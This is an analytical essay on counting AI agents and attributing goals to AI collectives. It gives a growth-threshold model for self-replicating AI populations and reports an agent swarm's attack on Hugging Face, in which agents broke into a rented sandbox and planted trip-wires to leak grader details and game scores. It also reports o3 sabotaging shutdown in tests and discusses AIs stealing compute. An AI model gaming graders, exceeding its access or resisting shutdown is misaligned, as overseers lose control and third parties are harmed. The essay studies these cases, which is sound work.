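Here τ is the average length of an attempt, and p(N) is the chance that an attempt by N units succeeds. A success adds κ new units, on average, for each existing one. During each attempt the population loses a share μ of its units, for example because somebody detects them and shuts them down. The population grows when p(N) is above

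p_crit = μ / κ

If a tenth of the units disappear during each attempt, and a success adds one new unit for every two existing ones, attempts have to succeed more than 20% of the time.

Larger groups succeed more often because their members can divide up the search for a way in. The model expresses this relative to a group of size N_ref that somebody has tested, with success rate p_ref:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) · (N / N_ref)^(−β)

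The "collaboration gain" β measures how quickly failures become rarer as the group grows. At β = 0.035, doubling the group lowers the chance of failure by about 2.4%. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the size at which decline turns into growth:

N_crit = N_ref · [(1 − p_ref) / (1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 units and finds a success rate of 0.10, but growth requires 0.20. The fraction in brackets is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives a threshold of about 463. The laboratory's 16 units would dwindle, but a group of 500 with the same abilities would grow. If the units worked independently, there would be no such threshold, because adding more would not improve each unit's chances.

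Another analyst might count each unit in the same population as ten, perhaps because each one consists of a controller and nine subagents. The recount below is this report's own calculation.

| Quantity | Original count | Every unit counted as ten |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the tested group | 16 | 160 |
| Success rate at that size | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Success rate needed for growth | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Collaboration gain β | 0.035 | 0.035 |
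| Threshold | 463 | 4,630 |
| Threshold in original units | 463 | 463 |

The required success rate stays the same because κ and μ are proportions. A count that has ten times as many units joining also has ten times as many for them to join. Success depends on N/N_ref, where the factor of ten cancels, so the same machines start to multiply at the same moment under both counts. Any other constant factor would also cancel, so the two analysts can disagree about what an individual is and still make identical predictions.

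This stops working when the factor isn't constant. Suppose the laboratory's 16 agents each had their own account, but agents outside it share accounts, ten to each. An analyst who counts accounts would put 16 into the formula and get a threshold of 463 accounts, which would contain 4,630 agents. If a population starts to grow at 463 agents, as in the original example, the real threshold is about 46 accounts. With 100 accounts, the analyst would predict a success rate of about 16% and a decline, but the 1,000 agents in them would succeed about 22% of the time and multiply.

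No single threshold in accounts could cover both arrangements, because 100 accounts might hold 100 agents or 1,000. Crawley and Tanaka avoid this problem by assuming that the mix of different kinds of unit stays the same as the population grows. The units can still differ from one another. If half of them counted as ten and half as one at every population size, the average would always be 5.5, and that factor would cancel too.

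Their rule that a controller and its subagents count as one unit when they act as one system could break the assumption. If agents become better coordinated as they multiply, the rule might apply to more of them, and the count could fall while the physical population grew. A population that collaborated perfectly would be a single unit, and a model of the number of units would be uninformative. Somebody has to decide where collaboration ends and acting as one system begins, and apply that decision the same way to small and large groups.

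In practice, uncertainty about β is a bigger problem than the choice of unit. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to results that OpenAI published for one, four and sixteen agents. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, β was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model did. With the rest of the example unchanged, those values give a threshold of anywhere from about 1,780 units down to 88. Crawley and Tanaka warn that three group sizes are too few to extrapolate from, and that the test did not involve adding agents to a population. They present the model as a way to think about the danger and not as a forecast.

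Other questions call for other stipulated units. Zhu and Cai evaluate a model together with its harness, its environment and whoever delegates the work. They deliberately leave out people who are merely affected, reasoning that these people may bear the consequences without having delegated anything, and need separate ways to complain and obtain a remedy. This unit suits a question about performance, but a court deciding on compensation would also need to include the injured people.

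A self-produced boundary could still be one cause of growth or decline in Crawley and Tanaka's model. A group that screened its recruits would add fewer units after each success. If screening lowered κ by a tenth and changed nothing else, the needed success rate would rise from 20% to about 22%, and the threshold from 463 units to about 1,036. But if screening also kept out saboteurs and so lowered losses by a tenth, the threshold would return to 463.

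## Is the collective that keeps its boundary the one that has the goal?

The collective that keeps its boundary is sometimes the one that has the goal, but we can't infer this from the boundary alone. A group of agents can control its own membership even when its members have different goals, and agents can pursue a goal together without keeping anyone out. So even if a boundary exists independently of observers and is the only one of its kind, it could still be the wrong one to use for attributing a goal.

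A goal in this sense is an outcome that a system keeps steering towards when circumstances change. A chess program has the goal of checkmate because it finds another route when its opponent blocks the one it was taking. It doesn't need to feel anything about winning to have that goal.

### Boundaries without goals, and goals without boundaries

Arbel and colleagues imagine two instances of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. Suppose both belong to a team that issues its own credentials that expire after ten hours, and only members can use the team's bank account. Each Claude signs the other's renewals, because with too few signers they would both lose the account. They maintain the boundary together, but the team has no goal of flying to either city. At most the team has an interest in keeping the account open, which each Claude shares because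 it needs the account to buy its own ticket.

People and machines far outside the group pursuing a goal can also contribute to it. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the agents worked partly from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that a customer of the cloud company Modal had rented. Wijk and colleagues describe how the agents hacked into it to get freer access to the internet. Agents also requested access to private datasets on Hugging Face and in a few cases received it. The customer who rented the sandbox and whoever approved the requests were helping with a project they had presumably never heard of. A boundary drawn around everyone who contributed to the goal would therefore include people who were not pursuing it.

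The six agents in the OpenLife experiment were close to being a collective with no common aim. Nobody assigned them a task, and one of them spent its time writing essays, yet they set up a network in which established agents vouched for one another. If such a network also controlled who could join, it could last for years without its members working towards a shared goal.

The best argument for linking the boundary to the goal is that staying in existence is itself an aim, and that a system's other aims come from it.

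### Goals that come from staying alive

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set three conditions that a system has to meet to count as an agent.

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody works there.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is a source of activity and doesn't merely undergo what happens to it. A gliding bird meets this condition although the wind supplies most of the energy, because small movements of its wings decide where it goes.
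- Normativity: the system regulates its activity according to norms, so that it can do well or badly by its own standard.

*Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* (Stapleton and Froese, 2015) traces norms to what a system needs to go on existing. A bacterium swims towards sugar because it has to digest sugar to survive, so finding sugar is good for the bacterium itself, regardless of what a biologist thinks. On this account, whatever has the boundary must also have the goal, because the goal is whatever keeps the thing inside the boundary going.

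Barandiaran and his co-authors support the individuality condition with a regress argument. If a system is an individual only because an observer picks it out, the observer must be an individual too. If that observer needs an observer too, the explanation never ends unless it reaches something that distinguishes itself, as an organism does. This shows that some individuals must define themselves, but not that every agent must, because a self-defining person could end the regress and then pick out a thermostat, a company or a swarm.

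In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk points out that the three conditions don't require an agent to be alive, and argues that this approach can therefore credit groups and human-machine systems with agency. Stapleton and Froese are more cautious. They consider a flock of birds whose members follow three rules: avoid collisions, match your neighbours' speed and direction, and stay near the centre. The flock exists only when the birds follow these rules, and whenever they do. It is never in a poor state that it could act to improve, so it has no needs or norms. An ant colony, by contrast, can run short of food or overheat while still being a colony, and its workers respond. It also uses chemical markers to tell members from strangers. Stapleton and Froese judged in 2015 that no existing software system made up of many programs met the conditions, either as a whole or in its parts.

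The ten agents with ten-hour credentials would resemble the colony more than the flock. If crashes reduced them to four, the group would still exist but would be in danger, since it needs three signers. The survivors could respond by admitting replacements, and keeping enough signers would then be a norm of the group's own. But this norm wouldn't explain why the agents maintain a codebase rather than, say, a mailing list, because that goal came from whoever gave them the work.

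### What were the July agents keeping going?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score on their tasks. According to the 2009 account, that goal should have helped sustain whatever had it.

A bacterium must find sugar to survive, but finding the right answer did not sustain the individual agents in the test. Each one stopped running once it had submitted its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong.

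Some agents gave up their runs early. They had invented "trip-wires", scripts that posted information about the automated grader to the message board after the agent that planted them had submitted its answer and stopped. That agent couldn't benefit from what its own trip-wire revealed, and a faulty trip-wire could make the agent fail. One volunteer's trip-wire, which about a dozen other agents had helped to prepare, revealed the beginning of the command that started the grader. Another agent, EARLY[big], hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but it believed the grader would reject its work anyway because it had already seen the right answer improperly. After others urged it on, it concluded "Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues could not establish how its experiment went.

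These sacrifices are the best evidence that the goal belonged to something larger than a single run. Ants also act for the colony at their own expense, but an ant that dies defending its nest helps to preserve a colony that will raise more ants. The July volunteers helped other agents to get a passing score, after which those agents would stop too, so the board would have emptied if the plan had worked for everyone.

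The agents did maintain some things. In one case, two agents agreed to watch each other's modified copy of a program they were supposed to attack, and to replace it if it vanished, so that the copies would survive if either agent crashed. But the copies were tools for getting a passing score, and neither agent needed them to keep itself running.

A defender of the 2009 account could apply it to the model instead of the agents. Training strengthens whatever earns a high score, so pursuing scores helped preserve that tendency in the weights. Similarly, greyhounds chase a mechanical hare because breeders kept the dogs that ran fastest. In both cases, though, someone else did the selecting. The attack also didn't benefit the research model, since OpenAI afterwards deactivated it, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it.

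The greyhound also gives us a reason to doubt the link, because it has a goal by any ordinary standard, although catching the hare wouldn't feed it. Self-maintenance is one source of goals, but so are training, breeding and instructions. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still grounds goals in self-maintaining systems, from simple protocells to human beings. By that standard, the July agents only behaved as though they had a goal, but the distinction matters little to a company whose servers they were breaking into.

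### Counting agents by what they want

Arbel and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting with behaviour that looks goal-directed. They ask which AIs share a goal, then try to create conditions in which a recognizable boundary forms around those AIs.

Thin identification, which traces an AI's action to a human, is hard because the people involved have reasons to hide. In one version of the household story, a user tells GPT-7 to build a network of hijacked machines, GPT-7 starts fifteen Qwens, and the Qwens lure an innocent Claude into the crime. Even careful users may prefer their agents to be untraceable in case something goes wrong.

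They argue that thin identification is not enough because the responsible human often could not have prevented the harm. They compare a legal system that relied on it alone to one in which the family of someone murdered by a Walmart employee can sue Walmart, but nobody can punish the employee. Where an AI makes decisions that no human reviews, they want the law to give the AI its own reasons to behave. This requires thick identification, which means sorting the AIs themselves by their goals.

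Their argument for using goals as the criterion involves identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter her, so the law has to tell the twins apart. If instead each twin is satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. To deter this pair, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

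The twins have two bodies in both versions, each with its own skin and metabolism, but for deterrence they count as two units in one version and one in the other. So a self-produced boundary, even a real one, doesn't determine the unit for every purpose.

Arbel and colleagues find the units by adapting an idea they trace to John Locke, that beliefs and desires belong to the same thinker if they work together to produce actions. A wish to fly to Istanbul and a belief that a certain website sells tickets lead to a purchase if one agent has both, but not if you have the wish and I have the belief.

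The criterion is harder to apply when agents exchange messages. In the household story, a Qwen may discover that a router accepts its default password while a Claude wants a faster connection. Once the Qwen reports its discovery, its belief and the Claude's desire together produce an action. Humans also combine beliefs and desires by talking, but we don't count a couple planning a holiday as one person. So the criterion needs a threshold for how closely the beliefs and desires must work together, and an observer would have to set it. Arbel and colleagues concede that such bundles of beliefs and desires are very hard to find in a swarm. Copies may share only part of their memory, an agent's weights and instructions may change while it works, and two instances may behave alike for different reasons.

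### A company that AIs run

Arbel and colleagues hope to avoid the search with their AI-run corporation, the "A-corp" (short for Algorithmic Corporation), which would give AIs reason to sort themselves. It would work like this:

1. The law lets an A-corp own property, sign contracts, sue and face lawsuits. Its human owner has to be on public record, which takes care of thin identification.
2. The certificate that the owner gives the AI manager works as a secret key, and whatever an AI does with it counts as the A-corp's action. The permissions that the manager passes on, called tokens, can be as narrow as spending up to $100.
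3. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, and the A-corp is how it holds them. Arbel and colleagues call this the resource constraint thesis.
4. The manager therefore guards the key, because it could not complain to a court if an AI with different goals misspent the money. AIs have no legal standing outside the A-corp.
5. Managers who choose badly lose the A-corp's money. It can then no longer pay for the computers its AIs run on, and it closes. The A-corps that survive are those that behave as if they had one coherent set of goals.

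A fine would then affect the A-corp as it affects a firm. Even managers who don't care about the law would take precautions, because a fine would leave them less to spend on their goals.

If the Claude that wants to go to Istanbul holds the key, it can let the Copenhagen Claude only compare prices for the ride to the airport. The Copenhagen Claude may accept, since it can't do much without an A-corp. The manager can widen the permissions as its trust grows.

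A short calculation, which Arbel and colleagues don't make, shows how choosy a manager should be. Let q be the chance that a newcomer shares the manager's goals, G the gain from admitting it if it does, and L the loss if it doesn't. Admitting it pays on average if

q · G > (1 − q) · L, or equivalently q > L / (G + L)

Before granting a token that could lose the A-corp $100 and would otherwise bring in $50, the manager should be more than 67% sure. Before granting full control of a $10,000 account, with a possible gain of $500, it should be more than 95% sure. Permission to read a public timetable carries almost no risk, so the manager can admit nearly anyone.

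The mechanism therefore leads managers to give power only to AIs that share their goals, while hiring others for small jobs. Arbel and colleagues accept this and compare it to a company whose founders share a vision and whose stock clerks want their wages. They add that if the managers depended on the work of a large, united group of lower-level agents, the A-corp's goals could come to match that group's. Identifying the unit that has the goal would therefore require knowing which powers each member holds, as well as who the members are.

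### Will the sorting work?

The incentive depends on managers that care about what happens after their current task. An agent that expects to stop tonight has little reason to fear a fine next month. Some of the July agents worked for results they would never see, so this problem needn't be fatal. But they worked for other agents' scores, which a court can't confiscate. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models adjust their behaviour as the legal consequences change. That supports the claim that AIs respond to incentives, but it doesn't test whether a group of them would organize itself around a shared goal.

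A human owner can also weaken the incentive by withdrawing the A-corp's money. The proposed solution is for an owner who wants good work to let the AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary.

The resource constraint is weaker for AIs that steal computing power. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI that copied its weights to a hidden server would struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer customers they can sue. An agent that spreads across other people's television boxes can use their computing power without buying it.

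Market selection has a different weakness. It removes A-corps that run out of money, and incoherence is only one cause of that. Many human firms stay profitable for decades while their sales and engineering departments work toward conflicting goals. An A-corp with a valuable patent could survive with managers that agree only on paying the bills. Selection might then produce something close to what the 2009 account describes, a collective whose one dependable goal is to stay solvent, even if no AI in it has that goal.

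The A-corp's AIs would not produce its outer boundary either. The state would create that boundary, and the AIs would compete within it. If the AIs all stopped working, the company would stay on the register until somebody dissolved it. They would maintain an inner boundary by issuing, renewing and withdrawing tokens, but a bank would accept those tokens only because a public registry certifies the key. The ten agents, by contrast, check one another's credentials themselves. A successful A-corp would therefore be poor evidence that AIs draw such boundaries unaided, though this is not a defect in a legal proposal.

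Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily, because some people can't ask for an AI's credentials, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, and others, such as money launderers, don't want to. They want the law to require AIs to use an A-corp for significant dealings with the public, and to require businesses to check that they do. This should help with contracts and payments. It would help less with the router in the household story, which let in anyone who knew the default password, because an AI breaking into a network could leave its certificate unused.

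Arbel and colleagues answer three broader objections. The first is that they treat software as if it were human. They reply that they predict behaviour and make no claim about feelings, which seems right but limited. The second is that an AI might obey the law only until it is rich enough to stop. They reply that an A-corp's wealth would at least be visible and open to confiscation, that lawful trade would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would have reason to defend the system. This is persuasive while courts can enforce their judgments, but the objection concerns a time when they can't. The third is that A-corps would gradually take over the economy and leave humans without influence. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI will bring great wealth in any case, and that voters could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. This assumes that voters would keep that power once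 A-corps owned much of the economy.

### Leaving the scale open

Choosing the unit of analysis before studying the system is risky because boundaries and goals can diverge in so many ways. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) makes this point about testing for awareness, which it defines as a system's ability to take in, store and use information for goal-directed action. Evaluators who test the drones in a swarm one at a time may miss what the swarm can do, while those who treat every collection of AI parts as a single agent may miss important differences among the parts. The paper recommends that an evaluation start out neutral about scale.

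Lee and colleagues ran an experiment with a swarm of robots that moved boxes. They varied how precisely the robots knew where the boxes were, and whether the robots could only detect their own faults or also diagnose them. The swarm was not most efficient when its robots had both the most precise locations and the ability to diagnose faults. Someone who tested single robots and added up their abilities would therefore have picked the wrong design.

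A rule that only systems with self-produced boundaries can have goals would also fix the scale of analysis in advance. In the July attack, it would have excluded the message board, because the board was open to anyone. Investigators would have had to explain about 1,200 agents separately, but much of what those agents did, including the sacrifices, makes sense only when the other agents are taken into account.

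Neutrality at the start still leaves a choice to make later, and the right choice depends on what the answer is for.

| Purpose | Unit that suits it | In the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | Whichever grouping gives the best predictions | The board for who would join the attack; the single agent for who would risk its run |
| Stopping an activity | Everything that could continue or restart it | The agents still running, their access, and the channel where newcomers found work |
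| Getting an AI to accept shutdown | Whatever the AI is trying to preserve | Often not the single run |
| Holding humans liable | The person or company that could have prevented the harm | OpenAI, to begin with, since it launched the agents |
| Deterring AIs | The AIs whose goals a penalty would set back | None that a court could reach, since the agents owned nothing |

The two rows on shutdown are easy to confuse. An engineer who wants to stop an attack has to find every part that can carry on without the rest. The July agents kept working after their main coordinators had gone, so turning off the coordinators may not be enough.

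Which unit an AI would resist losing depends on its goals. Arbel and colleagues discuss tests by Palisade in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy, resistance rose in every model that had already shown some. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models care about their copies. The result fits that reading, but the warning may also have made shutdown sound more serious in general.

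The answer matters for promises that companies make to their models. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly to give them less reason to resist being switched off. This may work if a model's goals belong to the weights, but not if they belong to a particular instance, whose task and memories would not be preserved with the weights. The goals could also belong to an A-corp, since its property and contracts would outlast any instance. Arbel and colleagues admit that an instance might still care about itself too.

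A court may need to hold the owner liable for careless supervision and also fine the A-corp to change how its AIs behave, just as it can penalize both an employer and an employee. Neither decision depends on whether the AIs made their own boundary, but the fine's effect depends on whether the A-corp contains all the AIs that share the goal. If half of them work through a second company, then like the twins who don't mind which of them goes to prison, they won't mind which company is fined.
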